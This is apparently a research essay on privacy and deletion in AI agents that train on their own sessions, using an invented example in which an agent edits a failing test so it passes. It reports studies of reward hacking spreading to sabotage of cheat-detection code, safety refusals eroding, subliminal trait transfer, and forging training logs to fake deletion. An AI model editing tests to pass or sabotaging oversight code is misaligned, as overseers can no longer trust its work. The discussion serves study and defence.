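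PhoneBook closely resembles TMEM's question-and-answer notes. The log line isn't in the input, so the model can't copy the number and has to store it.

### One bit per episode

Reinforcement learning seems far less suited than supervised training to storing facts such as phone numbers. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* explains why with an argument from information theory. In supervised training, every target token provides information, so the total grows with the length of the episode. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from one score per episode. If that score only records success or failure, it provides at most one bit, however long the episode is.

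The company tested this by training on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which yields at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million weights, so it should have ample room for everything the model could learn from the rewards. The adapter did match full training, in which all the model's weights change. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a personal blog post, describes 60 small training runs on memorizing a random value, which also showed the predicted advantage for supervised learning.

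The argument is reassuring in this example. Seven random digits contain about 23 bits, and the reward for session 117 is one bit. The night's 200 rewards together could specify at most eight such numbers, and only if success depended on them.

But this arithmetic counts only the information in the score, and rests on the assumption that the rest of the episode contains nothing new. That is reasonable for a mathematics problem, where the model writes the whole attempt. An agent also reads logs and messages it has never seen, and may repeat them. If the agent in session 117 had copied the phone number into a code comment, the reward would have raised the probability of text containing those digits. The single bit determines whether training reinforces the text, but doesn't limit how long or specific that text can be.

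The copied number would still have been visible in the log, and in Schwarzschild and colleagues' experiments this kind of visibility almost prevented memorization. They make no claims beyond supervised fine-tuning, so the protection may be weaker or stronger under reinforcement learning.

There is also direct evidence against the simplest reading of the argument. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) describes an attack on Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning on public questions. Given only the opening of its usual prompt format, the model generated 100,000 texts. Some contained training questions word for word, although the training objective rewards good answers rather than predicting the questions. Because the questions were public, the underlying model may have been trained on some of them earlier, so the attack doesn't establish how many it learned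 through reinforcement learning.

The argument does not cover systems that learn from more than a score. OpenClaw-RL also trains on hints, and Wang and colleagues describe the resulting training signal as a set of probability differences for each token. If a hint contains a phone number, the model has to learn to produce digits that are no longer in its input, as with the redacted canaries.

Reinforcement learning can also make memorized private data easier to extract. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, started with models that had memorized email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of the bankrupt company's emails. They trained the models by reinforcement learning on 1,052 factual questions containing no personal data. Given a person's name, DeepSeek-V3.1 could supply 31 of 200 addresses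 before this training and 74 afterwards. The researchers had excluded addresses that anyone could guess from the name, and the models never produced any of 100 invented addresses, so the models were recalling addresses rather than guessing them.

The study covers only one type of data and reports the best checkpoint from each run, which probably makes the increase look larger than is typical. Still, if an agent trains every night, an auditor may fail to extract a number on day 2 and succeed on day 60, even if the number did not come up in any session in between.

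### Why a few bits can change a habit

Reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour quickly even though each reward carries little information. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog post, suggests that this is because all of the information in a reward concerns success at the task. Supervised training gives a model a great deal of information, but most of it concerns details that don't affect whether the task succeeds. The few bits from a reward can't teach a model a language, but they can shift it towards something it can already do, sometimes in as few as ten training steps.

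That explanation fits session 117 well. The agent can already repair code and edit a test, so training only has to change how often it does each. The reward's one bit is enough to favour one of those options, but not to specify a phone number, which takes 23 bits.

The two kinds of training also treat a bad habit differently. Supervised fine-tuning on the trajectory teaches the model to imitate the test edit, regardless of the trajectory's score. Reinforcement learning would make the edit less likely if the scoring procedure caught it. In the example, the procedure missed it, so each night's training reinforces sessions in which the same kind of edit worked.

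### Safety that wears away

Training can also change habits that none of the training episodes were about. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models before and after the models trained on their own experience. In one system, Absolute-Zero, a model sets itself coding tasks and then solves them. Another, AgentGen, generates environments and planning tasks and trains on those. The researchers gave the trained models harmful requests from standard safety tests and had automated judges rate the responses. Every model they tested this way was less safe after training.

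Safety fell gradually in two 7-billion-weight models trained with Absolute-Zero for 200 steps and tested every ten. SEAgent learns to operate a computer by practising on tasks it recently failed. After this training, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

The most quoted figure from this work is the drop in a coding agent's refusal rate on requests for harmful code, from 99.4% to 54.4%, after it had gathered strategies from earlier tasks. Those strategies were text in its prompt and its weights never changed, so removing the text should restore the old behaviour.

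Self-generated data may not be the cause. Zhang and Mireshghallah cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instructions also weakened a model's safety training, so almost any further training might do it. Either explanation is a problem for a retention rule, because the coding tasks contained nothing harmful and an operator looking for the episodes responsible would have no obvious ones to delete.

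### When cheating spreads

Cursor's experience with Composer showed that live training can teach a model to exploit its reward. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study at Anthropic, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) asked what else such a model learns. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making the program exit with a success signal before the tests can fail. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating.

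At about the same point in training that the model learned to cheat, it began to do worse on tests of unrelated misconduct. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety research project, it tried in 12% of cases to make the code worse at detecting cheating, although nothing in the training had rewarded sabotage.

When the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misconduct disappeared. A plausible interpretation is that training on cheating also strengthens a general tendency to act against people's wishes only when the cheating is forbidden.

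In session 117, the agent used the same sort of cheat without permission. But Anthropic's researchers gave their model knowledge of the cheats and chose tasks where they worked, so the model was repeatedly rewarded for cheating. One edited test among 200 sessions reinforces cheating much less. The danger is that the example company's scoring procedure will miss the next edited test too, and that the habit will become common enough to spread in this way.

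### Traits in data that don't mention them

A company that discovers the habit might remove every session with an edited test and train on the rest. Experiments in *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) show how such filtering can fail.

The researchers gave a model, the teacher, a preference for owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't purely a list of numbers, then fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student was originally the same model as the teacher, without the preference. It named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, although its training data contained no words.

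The effect also occurred with worse traits. A teacher that had become malicious through training on insecure code passed on some of that malice through number lists, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

The transfer generally failed when the teacher and student came from different base models. A simplified version of the researchers' mathematical argument explains why. Let the student have weights θ, and let the teacher have weights θ + εd, where d is the direction of the change that gave it the trait and ε is small. For some input, let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about εJd. If the student takes one small gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by:

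s = ηεJᵀJd

where η is a positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether the step goes towards the teacher, multiply it by d:

d · s = ηε‖Jd‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never points away from the trait, whatever the input was about. If the student comes from another base model, its matrix J is different, so the conclusion no longer follows.

Redacting words such as "owl" would not have removed the trait in these experiments, because it was in small regularities in how the teacher chose among acceptable outputs. Filtering is still useful, because training data that shows an agent editing a test teaches that habit to models built on any base model.

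In the company's ordinary nightly update, each model trains on text that it generated itself, so subliminal learning has no new trait to pass on. But suppose the company finds the test-editing habit on day 30, restores the checkpoint from before day 1, and fine-tunes it on the sessions from days 2 to 30 that contain no edited tests. Models with the habit generated many of those sessions, and they share a base with the restored checkpoint, so the habit could return even though the data look clean. The strength of this effect is uncertain because the experiments used teachers with strong, deliberately implanted traits. This particular risk should be much lower if the company uses the same sessions to train next year's model on a different base.

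### Session 117 under five kinds of update

The table applies these results to the phone number and the habit. Its entries are inferences, because the experiments used other models and data.

| Update | Phone number | Habit of editing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on the whole trajectory | A weak trace from one session; a strong one if the agent reads the same log in many sessions | Strengthened, whatever the score |
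| Supervised training on the agent's own text | Unlikely to survive, unless the agent repeats the number and a filter has hidden the original | Strengthened, whatever the score |
| Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail score | Unlikely to survive, with the same exception | Strengthened, because the edit counted as a success |
| Adapter trained on the agent's question-and-answer notes | Likely to survive for as long as the adapter, if the notes contain it | Strengthened if the notes recommend it |
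| Distillation from users' hints | May survive if a hint contains it | Weakened if a user objects; unaffected by hints if nobody notices |

The example company uses reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail score, so the phone number probably can't be recovered from its weights. The update still strengthens the habit.

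## Why expiry, provenance and deletion do not carry over

On day 60, customer C-88 asks the company to delete everything it has kept from session 117. One query deletes the records from the external store. For the weights, the company first has to decide what would count as deletion, because there is no separate record to check for afterwards. If the agent declines to give the phone number, it may only have learned to decline, with the number still stored in the weights.

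### Deletion as a comparison with another model

Researchers usually define deletion from weights by comparison with a **retrained reference**, the model that would have resulted from training without the removed data. Write D for all the training data, F for the part to remove, A for the training procedure, and U for whatever procedure the company uses to remove F. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, give this condition for exact deletion:

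distribution of U(A(D), F) = distribution of A(D without F)

The left side describes the weights after training on everything and then removing F, and the right side describes the weights after training without F. The condition compares distributions because training involves chance, for example in the order of the data, so two runs on the same data give two different models. The company therefore has to reach each possible set of weights as often as retraining would, rather than reach one particular set. Matching the retrained model on a list of test questions isn't enough, because the two models may differ on other questions.

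Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, relax the condition to a bound. For every set E of possible models, and apart from a small chance of failure:

Pr[result of U is in E] ≤ e^α × Pr[result of retraining is in E] + β

If β is zero and α is 0.1, no outcome is more than about 10% more likely than it would be after retraining. If α is 5 instead, an outcome can be 148 times as likely. Gupta and colleagues worry that a company might advertise such a guarantee without mentioning how weak its parameters make it.

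Retraining satisfies the definition automatically. On day 60 the example company could restore the checkpoint from before day 1 and rerun every update without session 117. On day 91 the retention job deletes all 200 trajectories from day 1, including the 199 needed to rerun the first update, so the company can no longer do this. The store's 90-day rule therefore also sets a deadline for deleting a session from the weights by retraining.

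### Why no single weight holds an episode

Could the company take session 117 out without rerunning anything? That would be easy if each episode had its own place in the model. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, use the term "slot-based" for memories that give every item separate storage. Training doesn't work this way. In its basic form, which Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, write out, one step on a batch of b examples is:

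w_new = w − η × (1/b) × Σ ∇L_i(w)

The gradient ∇L_i(w) has an entry for every trainable weight, so each example can change all of them. The step averages these gradients. If the company takes one step per night, session 117's gradient is one of the 200 averaged on day 1, and 89 later steps change the same weights again.

An engineer might record session 117's push and subtract it later. Thudi and colleagues describe a method that does this, called Amnesiac Machine Learning. Two steps are enough to see what it misses. Let g₁ be the push from session 117 and g₂ the push from the next night's data:

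w₁ = w₀ − η g₁(w₀)

w₂ = w₁ − η g₂(w₁)

Subtracting the first update from w₂ leaves w₀ − η g₂(w₁), but training without session 117 would have given w₀ − η g₂(w₀). The results differ because the second update was computed at w₁, the weights the first update produced. Every later update also depends on the first.

### Forged training records

Suppose the company says it has retrained, and hands an auditor a log of every checkpoint and every batch. The auditor loads a checkpoint, reruns the next step on the listed batch, and accepts the step if the result is within a small distance ε of the next checkpoint in the log. Thudi and colleagues showed how a dishonest company could pass this test without retraining. They call the trick **forging**. For each step that used the unwanted record, the company does the following:

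1. It draws many candidate batches from the data that remain after removing the record.
2. It computes where each batch would have moved the weights.
3. It writes into the log the batch that comes closest to the real next checkpoint.

An operator can forge a training log that omits a deleted record by substituting other batches that produce nearly the same updates, without changing the model's weights. Thudi and colleagues tried this on LeNet5, a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, the weights after a forged step differed from the real checkpoint by about 10⁻⁶.

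Larger batches made forging much easier because a batch's push is an average, and averages of many random examples cluster around the same mean. If σ² measures how much the pushes of single examples vary, the chance that the push of a batch of b examples lies farther than ε from the mean is at most σ²/(bε²). Two large batches with no example in common can therefore produce nearly the same step. Cursor's live updates need very large batches, which by this formula makes them easier to forge.

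Training with or without a given record can thus produce the same weights, so an auditor who has only the weights can't establish that a company deleted anything. Thudi and colleagues conclude that deletion is a property of the procedure, and that somebody outside the company has to check that the procedure ran. The distributional definition still holds if the company fixes its training procedure in advance, including the random draw of batches, because a forger chooses the batches deliberately.

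Later work has made forging look harder. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that rerunning an honest step also gives a small error, because processors add numbers in varying order. They measured this noise on four small models. When a forger replaced a whole batch, the error was usually at least 10,000 times as large as the noise, so an auditor who sets ε at the noise level would catch the forgery. They also report a stricter argument by Baluta and colleagues that an honest step should reproduce exactly on the original hardware and software with the original random seeds.

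But detection was weakest in the case most like session 117. In bfloat16, a coarse number format common in training language models, replacing one example in 100 gave errors as large as the noise or about ten times larger. The example company would be replacing only one trajectory in 200. An auditor can also fail an honest company. The same step differed by up to 10⁻⁶ between two types of graphics processor, but an auditor who tested only on their own machine might set the limit at 10⁻⁸.

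*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) shows that forging data are rare. For examples with d dimensions, the set that imitates a given push to within ε has a volume that shrinks roughly as ε^((d−r)/2), where r is a number below d that depends on the model. Random data will almost never fall in that set, so a forger has to construct odd examples, which statistical tests might expose. The theorem does not rule out such deliberate forgery, and it applies to continuous data, whereas a trajectory is discrete text.

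All of these replies assume that the auditor has the log, including the batches. At the example company, the retention job deletes the batches from day 91 onwards, so the auditor can no longer check any claim about the early updates. Cryptography might solve this problem. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the data, and it includes defences against forging. A company could produce such a proof while it still had the trajectories and keep only the proof. For ordinary model services, though, *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) still finds no verification method that is both broadly applicable and accurate.

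### Provenance becomes an estimate

The company can keep exact provenance for its weights by recording which trajectories entered which checkpoint. This table is easy to maintain, and retraining requires it. But it doesn't show how each trajectory affected the agent's behavior. When the agent edits another test on day 60, the company can't use the table to identify the session it learned this from.

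**Influence estimates** try to fill this gap. They estimate how a model's output would change if somebody retrained it without a given example. One of the simpler ones, TracIn, uses saved checkpoints w₁, w₂ and so on:

influence of z on y = Σ_k η_k ∇L(w_k; z) · ∇L(w_k; y)

Here z is a training episode and y is the output we want to explain. A term is positive when a training step on z would also have made y more probable. Classical influence functions add a correction for how the loss curves around the trained weights.

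Every such score is computed for a particular output. An auditor can therefore find which sessions pushed the model towards a given test edit, but can't list everything the model retained from session 117. The scores also rank all 18,000 sessions, and most are small but few are exactly zero.

The rankings get less trustworthy as models grow. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found influence functions fragile and inaccurate on larger networks, and notes that repeated retraining, the alternative, is infeasible even for moderately sized models. *Under the Influence* (2026) tested influence functions on the data used to pretrain language models. The examples they selected were relevant on average, but some lacked the property in question, sometimes sharing only a feature that tends to accompany it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that recent studies also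 found that the scores can correspond only weakly to the effect of actually filtering the data.

Influence estimates have been tested less on reinforcement learning, which the example company uses. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) gave a 1.5-billion-weight model a behaviour whose cause was known: when the prompt contained one nonsense word, the model answered with another. A short round of supervised training introduced the link, and reinforcement learning then strengthened it by giving a bonus to some of the early attempts that contained the word. Nautiyal tested whether influence estimates could find the attempts that had received the bonus.

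The methods found the training steps in which the model learned something, but within those steps none beat chance by more than about three percentage points at identifying the attempts responsible for the behaviour. Across all steps, about 40% of the attempts they ranked highest were responsible, against 9% by chance, but ranking by the size of the weight change alone, without reference to the behaviour, did about as well. The example company already knows on which night it trained on each session, so it would learn nothing new from a method like this.

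Nautiyal then scored individual texts, correcting for fluency, and measured how often a text with the behaviour scored higher than one without it, where 0.5 is chance. Three runs with identical settings gave 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63. When Nautiyal sampled fresh text from the second run's model, the result fell from 0.62 to 0.53. An auditor who ran the analysis only once could therefore link a session to the behaviour, or rule it out, by chance.

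This is one independent researcher's experiment on a small model with an artificial behaviour, but retraining did confirm the cause. In an earlier, closely matched setup, retraining without the attempts that caused the behaviour reduced it by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing equally many random attempts changed nothing. Nautiyal also found a more promising signal in the gradients of the trigger word's own tokens, which pointed in the expected direction in all three runs.

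### Does forgetting do the work of expiry?

Neural networks are known for **catastrophic forgetting**, in which training on new data damages what a model learned before. Dorovatas and colleagues treat it as the central obstacle to continual learning. Someone writing a retention rule might welcome it as automatic expiry, since the company could perhaps wait for later training to erase old data instead of removing it from the weights deliberately.

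A toy model shows when that hope is reasonable. The numbers are an illustration. Let w be a single weight that measures how strongly the agent leans towards editing tests, and let x be the value that the day's data pull it towards. Each night the weight moves a twentieth of the way:

w_new = w + 0.05 (x − w) = 0.95w + 0.05x

Suppose an episode shifts w on day 1. If x is independent of w, the shift shrinks by 5% each night. After 90 updates, about 1% of it is left (0.95⁹⁰), which most people would accept as expiry.

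But the agent generates its own training data, so an agent that tends to edit tests will produce sessions with edited tests. If x = 0.9w plus noise, then w_new = 0.95w + 0.045w plus noise, and 99.5% of the shift remains after each nightly update. About 64% remains after 90 updates, and it would take about two and a half years to fall to 1%.

| The day's data | Nightly factor | Left after 90 updates |
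|---|---|---|
| x independent of w | 0.95 | 1% |
| x = 0.5w + noise | 0.975 | 10% |
| x = 0.9w + noise | 0.995 | 64% |
| x = w + noise | 1 | 100% |
| x = 1.1w + noise | 1.005 | 157% |

In the last row, the data exaggerate the tendency that produced them, and the effect of the episode grows. Session 117 could become an example of this, because the reward is higher when tests are edited.

The toy model isolates one mechanism, which is that forgetting slows down when new data resemble what the model already does. Its percentages can't be used to predict anything about an actual agent, because real networks are nonlinear, with billions of interacting weights, and reinforcement learning doesn't simply average its data.

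The experiments in the previous section gave mixed results for facts. With a constant learning rate, early codes faded but did not disappear, and most of the personal data in the gap-filling model survived further training. A detail that seems to have expired can also come back without the model being trained on it again, as some addresses did in Zhang and Mireshghallah's models.

If the model is trained on the phone number again, relearning may be quick. Suppose the probability of the correct digit at one position has faded to 0.3. To guarantee that digit under greedy decoding, training has to lower the loss from 1.2 to the 0.69 threshold. A model that had never been trained on the number, and gave each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1, would have to lower it from 2.3. The required drop in loss is therefore about two thirds smaller for the model that was trained on the number before.

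Forgetting is also untargeted. The coding models that Shao and colleagues tested lost some of their safety training while practising code, so a company that relies on forgetting to remove a model's bad habit may find that a good one disappears first. Engineers therefore try to prevent forgetting, and according to Dorovatas and colleagues the dominant method has been rehearsal, which means storing old examples and training on them again. If the example company rehearsed from its 90-day store, it could still be training on session 117 on day 90, the night before the record expires.

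### Later episodes carry the earlier one

The 0.9w in the toy model also complicates deletion. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, observes that in a system that collects its own data, each observation changes the learner and, through the learner, the data that come next. "Training without session 117" can therefore mean two things. The company can retrain on the later sessions as they happened, which Rege calls replay, or it can ask what sessions an agent that never learned from session 117 would have produced.

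In an invented example with two sessions, an agent can either edit the test or repair the code, and both always earn a reward of 1. The agent starts with a 50% chance of editing the test. Under the update rule that Rege uses for a similar case, with a step size of 0.5, a rewarded edit in session 1 raises that chance to 73%, and the changed agent then produces session 2.

Now the company deletes session 1 and retrains from the start on the record of session 2. The agent ends at 0.73 if that record shows an edit and at 0.27 if it shows a repair. An edit is more likely, so the average is 0.61. An agent that had never learned from session 1 would have edited in session 2 half the time and ended at 0.50 on average. The extra 0.11 is session 1's influence, which remains in the record of session 2.

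Rege proves that replaying logs can't in general recover the second quantity, and gives a case in which the two quantities have opposite signs. In the toy model of forgetting, 64% of the original shift remains. Replay holds every later x fixed, so it would remove only the 1% that remains when the data are independent of the weight. The rest comes through the later data and would stay.

On the strict reading, deleting session 117 on day 91 extends to all 17,800 sessions from days 2 to 90, because a model that had trained on session 117 produced every one. Nobody can build the strict reference for a live service, since customers would have to repeat three months of work with a different agent. For systems that change over time, Xu, Du and colleagues suggest replaying the history without the event and holding other inputs fixed where feasible. That seems good enough for the phone number, which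 can pass through later sessions only if they contain it or something derived from it, and the company can search them for the digits. It isn't good enough for the habit of editing tests, because a habit spreads through the sessions that replay keeps.

Methods for tracing influence in reinforcement learning face the same circularity. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) deals with it by attributing only within one round of training, where the data are already fixed. *RL-IF* (2026) extends attribution beyond a single round. Rege identifies one case in which logs are enough to answer the strict question, when the learner affects later data only through action probabilities that the operator knows. The operator can then reweight each logged session by how likely the other agent would have been to act the same way. A company knows its model's probabilities, but the method fails if customers also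 change their requests because the agent has changed, as they probably would over three months.

Deletion requests depend on the model too. C-88 may have asked because the agent repeated the phone number to someone. Gupta and colleagues showed that this dependence can break deletion methods that work when requests are independent of the model. Their example divides the data at random into three parts, trains a separate model on each, and lets the three vote. Every record has one duplicate, and each model only looks up the records it has seen, so the vote is right about a record only if its two copies landed in different parts, which happens two thirds of the time. To delete a record, the company retrains only the model whose part held it. If people then delete exactly the records that the system gets right, it gets every remaining record wrong. Full retraining would divide the data afresh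 and get about two thirds of them right. Gupta and colleagues also built a version of the attack that worked on image classifiers.

Their definition allows newly added data to depend on earlier models, as an agent's later sessions do. But it compares the result with retraining on the data the company now holds, which include those later sessions. The company could therefore fully meet the definition while session 117 continued to influence the model through 17,800 other sessions.

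One person's deletion request can also create problems for others. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) gives an example in which a company processes all its deletion requests together and publishes a final model, which then reproduces the personal information of a man called Bob. Bob had to decide whether to request deletion before he could see how the other deletions would affect the model.

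A company could limit all of this dependence with differential privacy, which bounds how much any one episode can change the weights and therefore how much it can affect later episodes through them. The company has to apply differential privacy before the update runs.

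## Deciding which episodes may be trained on

On the evening of day 1, session 117 is still one of 200 files. The company can edit it, hold it back or delete it, and anyone can check the result by opening the file. A day later, the same decision could mean retraining a model. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) argues on similar grounds that developers should protect data before training instead of relying only on changing the weights afterwards.

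### What a filter catches

A redaction filter finds personal data in a text and replaces it. A simple pattern, such as three digits, a hyphen and four digits, is enough to find 555-0142. Names follow no such pattern, so many tools add a neural network that labels them. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) describes one such model, which has 1.5 billion weights and covers eight categories of private information. A filter can also remove too much. One that blanked every version number and error code would make the example company's sessions useless for training. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) scores four designs on both the personal data they find and the business terms they leave alone.

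In *TrajLong*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cleaned real agent trajectories from software development and office work before training on them. They replaced phone numbers, passwords, personal file paths and similar details with invented values of the same type, searching tool results and commands as well as messages. They discarded whole trajectories that contained prominent company names or involved internal documents. They then discarded those whose task a language model judged to concern sensitive personal information or a confidential project. The example company could hardly adopt the rule on internal documents, because its agent works on internal code all day.

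Peng and colleagues used the same invented value wherever a detail recurred in a trajectory. In session 117, the log line and any message repeating the number would show the same false number. This avoids the partial redaction that made Schwarzschild and colleagues' models memorize codes, but it works only if the filter finds every copy. If a filter has an independent 95% chance of catching each copy, the chance that it misses at least one of three is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. So once the filter has found a number, the company should search the whole session for the same digits.

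Peng and colleagues don't report how often their cleaning misses something, and the measured rates come from other kinds of text. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) reports that a recall of about 0.95, meaning that the filter finds 95% of the identifiers, counts as a practical benchmark for clinical notes. It also calculates that a set of search queries that Alphabet has to share under EU law would need a recall of 0.976 under one set of assumptions about attackers. If a tenth of the example company's 18,200 sessions in 13 weeks contained one phone number each, a recall of 0.95 would let 91 numbers through, and 0.976 would let 44 through.

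Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *RedactionBench*, tested 35 models on 200 documents from 11 fields. Their R-Score divides the share of clearly sensitive items covered by a total that grows with every unnecessary redaction:

R-Score = items covered / (sensitive items + penalties for redacting too much)

A filter loses points both for missing sensitive items and for blanking harmless passages, so its score can't be read as a miss rate. For example, a filter that covered all ten sensitive items but also blanked five harmless passages would typically score 10/15, or 0.67. Privacy Filter scored 0.58, and frontier models with file-editing tools averaged 0.71. In a study with 85 participants, people redacted 89.4% of the clearly sensitive items but only 47.7% of those whose sensitivity depends on context.

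Published scores also depend on the labels in the test data. When OpenAI (2026) reviewed its filter's apparent mistakes for the model card, it found that many were errors in the labels. The company would learn more by planting invented phone numbers in a few hundred of its own sessions and counting how many its filter finds.

Even a perfect filter for names and numbers can leave a person identifiable, especially when the text describes something unusual. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports that a language model told to recover the original details from messages with placeholders recovered only 1.53% of them. But *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) describes an attack on interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had redacted and published. An agent with web search matched the projects in the interviews to published papers. *AgentDoxx* (2026) reports that the attack identified 6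 people from 24 transcripts that mentioned specific projects.

*Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026) tests for both risks by having a language model attack the redacted text. A record fails if the model recovers any direct identifier, or if the remaining clues give a re-identification risk above 0.2, which corresponds to the person being hidden among fewer than five people. The company could run this test on a sample of each night's sessions before training.

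Missed numbers justify this effort because later training may not remove them. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* found that the recovery of phone numbers stayed level or rose slightly after further training in three of four kinds of test.

### What a filter misses

The command that edited the test in session 117 contains no personal data, so every filter described above would let it through. *RedAct* (2026) shows that the useful part of a trajectory can be its procedure, which another model can learn through fine-tuning. Its method has to rewrite selected parts of the trajectory to protect the procedure.

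General quality checks might miss the edit too. Peng and colleagues reject a trajectory if the agent makes the same call four times in a row, or if more than 70% of the tool responses are errors. They value trajectories in which the agent recovers from an error. Session 117 has a failing test followed by a passing one, so a careless judge could mistake the cheat for a recovery.

The company needs a rule for this habit, such as flagging any session in which the agent changed a test that then passed. Somebody has to review the flagged sessions, because developers sometimes ask for tests to be changed. If the company discards the sessions in which the agent cheated, the agent gets no penalty for cheating. Cursor's model learned to make invalid tool calls under a similar discard rule. In reinforcement learning, it is usually better to replace the phone number, keep the session and correct its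 score to a failure.

Neither step helps much if the company fine-tunes an earlier checkpoint on text from a model that already has the habit, because subliminal learning can pass on a trait even when the text shows no sign of it.

### Waiting thirty days

Some people will ask for deletion whatever the filter does. The company could delay training on each session until most such requests have arrived. The following figures are assumptions for illustration:

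| | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Sessions in 13 weeks, at 200 a day | 18,200 |
| Sessions that somebody eventually asks to delete (1%) | 182 |
| Requests that arrive within 30 days (80%) | about 146 |
| Requests that arrive after training | about 36 |

With a 30-day wait, the company handles about 146 requests by deleting files, and only 36 concern the weights. It should measure its own request times before choosing a waiting period, since the benefit depends entirely on them.

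Waiting to train also makes it easier to remove a session's influence on later sessions. Suppose C-88 had asked on day 20. The company could remove session 117 and any later session in which the agent retrieved line m-0117 from the external store, because all of them would still be in the queue. No session would carry an influence from 117 through the weights, because no checkpoint had trained on it. After training, even retraining on the later sessions as they happened would leave some of that influence in place.

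But C-88 asked on day 60, so session 117 is one of the 36. Late requests like this can be expected when customers complain because the model has revealed something from its weights, since that can only happen after training. Delaying training then delays those requests too.

The company stores trajectories for 90 days, which limits how long it can wait before training on them. If it trains on session 117 on the night of day 31, it has about 60 days to restore an earlier checkpoint and retrain before the trajectories from the day of that session expire. A longer wait would catch more requests before training but leave less time to retrain for those that arrive afterward. Keeping trajectories longer would add to the privacy risk. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) studies how well a model can infer a user's profile from records of an agent's tool calls, and recommends keeping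 those records for less time.

The larger cost falls on methods that need on-policy data. With a nightly update and a 30-day wait, the company would eventually always train on sessions from a checkpoint 30 updates old. At Cursor's pace of one update every five hours, the gap would be 144 updates. Reinforcement learning handles this gap with a ratio:

ratio = probability of the action under the current model / probability under the model that took it

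Suppose the old model edited a failing test 50% of the time and the current one does so 10% of the time. The ratio of the current probability to the old one is 0.2. Standard methods limit the effect of actions whose ratio falls outside a narrow range, often 0.8 to 1.2, and so lose much of the useful information in old sessions. Without this limit, training can keep lowering the probability of actions that the current model almost never takes. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces the instability of training on old data largely to such updates, and finds that the old data still contain a useful signal.

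Old data hurt standard methods in all the experiments. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports that accuracy fell for every algorithm tested when an 8-billion-weight model made 16 updates from each batch of attempts instead of 4. *BAPO* (2025) found that training became less stable and the model explored less as the data aged. But a corrected method did better than standard ones in *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (2026), which simulated a delay close to the company's, with actions taken by checkpoints up to 30 updates old. Standard methods stalled at about ten times the corrected method's error, and the corrected method still beat them at a delay of 100 updates. So a 30-day wait looks feasible for the example company if it changes its algorithm, though nobody in these studies tested it on a live coding agent.

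Supervised fine-tuning doesn't need on-policy data, so the main drawback of waiting is the delay. That delay may be too long for personal agents. A user with one session a day would see OpenClaw-RL adapt after about ten days without a wait and about forty days with one. A wait isn't possible with TMEM, because it writes to its adapter during an episode.

### A record of what went into each checkpoint

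When C-88's request arrives on day 60, the company has to know whether it trained on session 117, in what form, and which checkpoints followed. A **lineage record** holds this information. Here is an invented entry for a company that filters, waits 30 days and then trains:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Episode | session 117, day 1, customer C-88 |
| Form used in training | trajectory with tool results masked; one phone number replaced by filter version 4 |
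| Exact text | file 117-r4; delete on day 91 |
| Stored notes in the prompt | none |
| Notes written from the episode | m-0117 |
| Score | 1 (tests passed); test edit not flagged |
| Update | night of day 31, position 117 of 200 |
| Checkpoint before and after | c-000, c-001 |
| Later checkpoints | all from c-002 onwards |

The two rows about notes link episodes that share information outside the weights. If session 8,012 had retrieved m-0117, its entry would record the retrieval, so anyone handling a deletion request for session 117 would find session 8,012 too. Peng and colleagues apply a similar rule when they remove benchmark questions from their training data. If a benchmark question appears in a trajectory or in any question-answer pair made from it, they discard the trajectory and all its pairs.

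The form matters most for TMEM's question-answer pairs and OpenClaw-RL's hints, which are the last readable form of the memory. The company might keep the whole trajectory of session 117 without knowing that the agent had condensed it into "Change the value it expects." An auditor who reads that pair before training can remove it.

These systems don't record everything that such an entry needs. Ren and colleagues have the agent return a list of instruction-output pairs. The format has no field for the source, so the operator's software would have to add the session number before the system clears the context. The source is easier to record in OpenClaw-RL. Wang and colleagues explain that every request to its server carries a session identifier, which an operator could attach to each hint.

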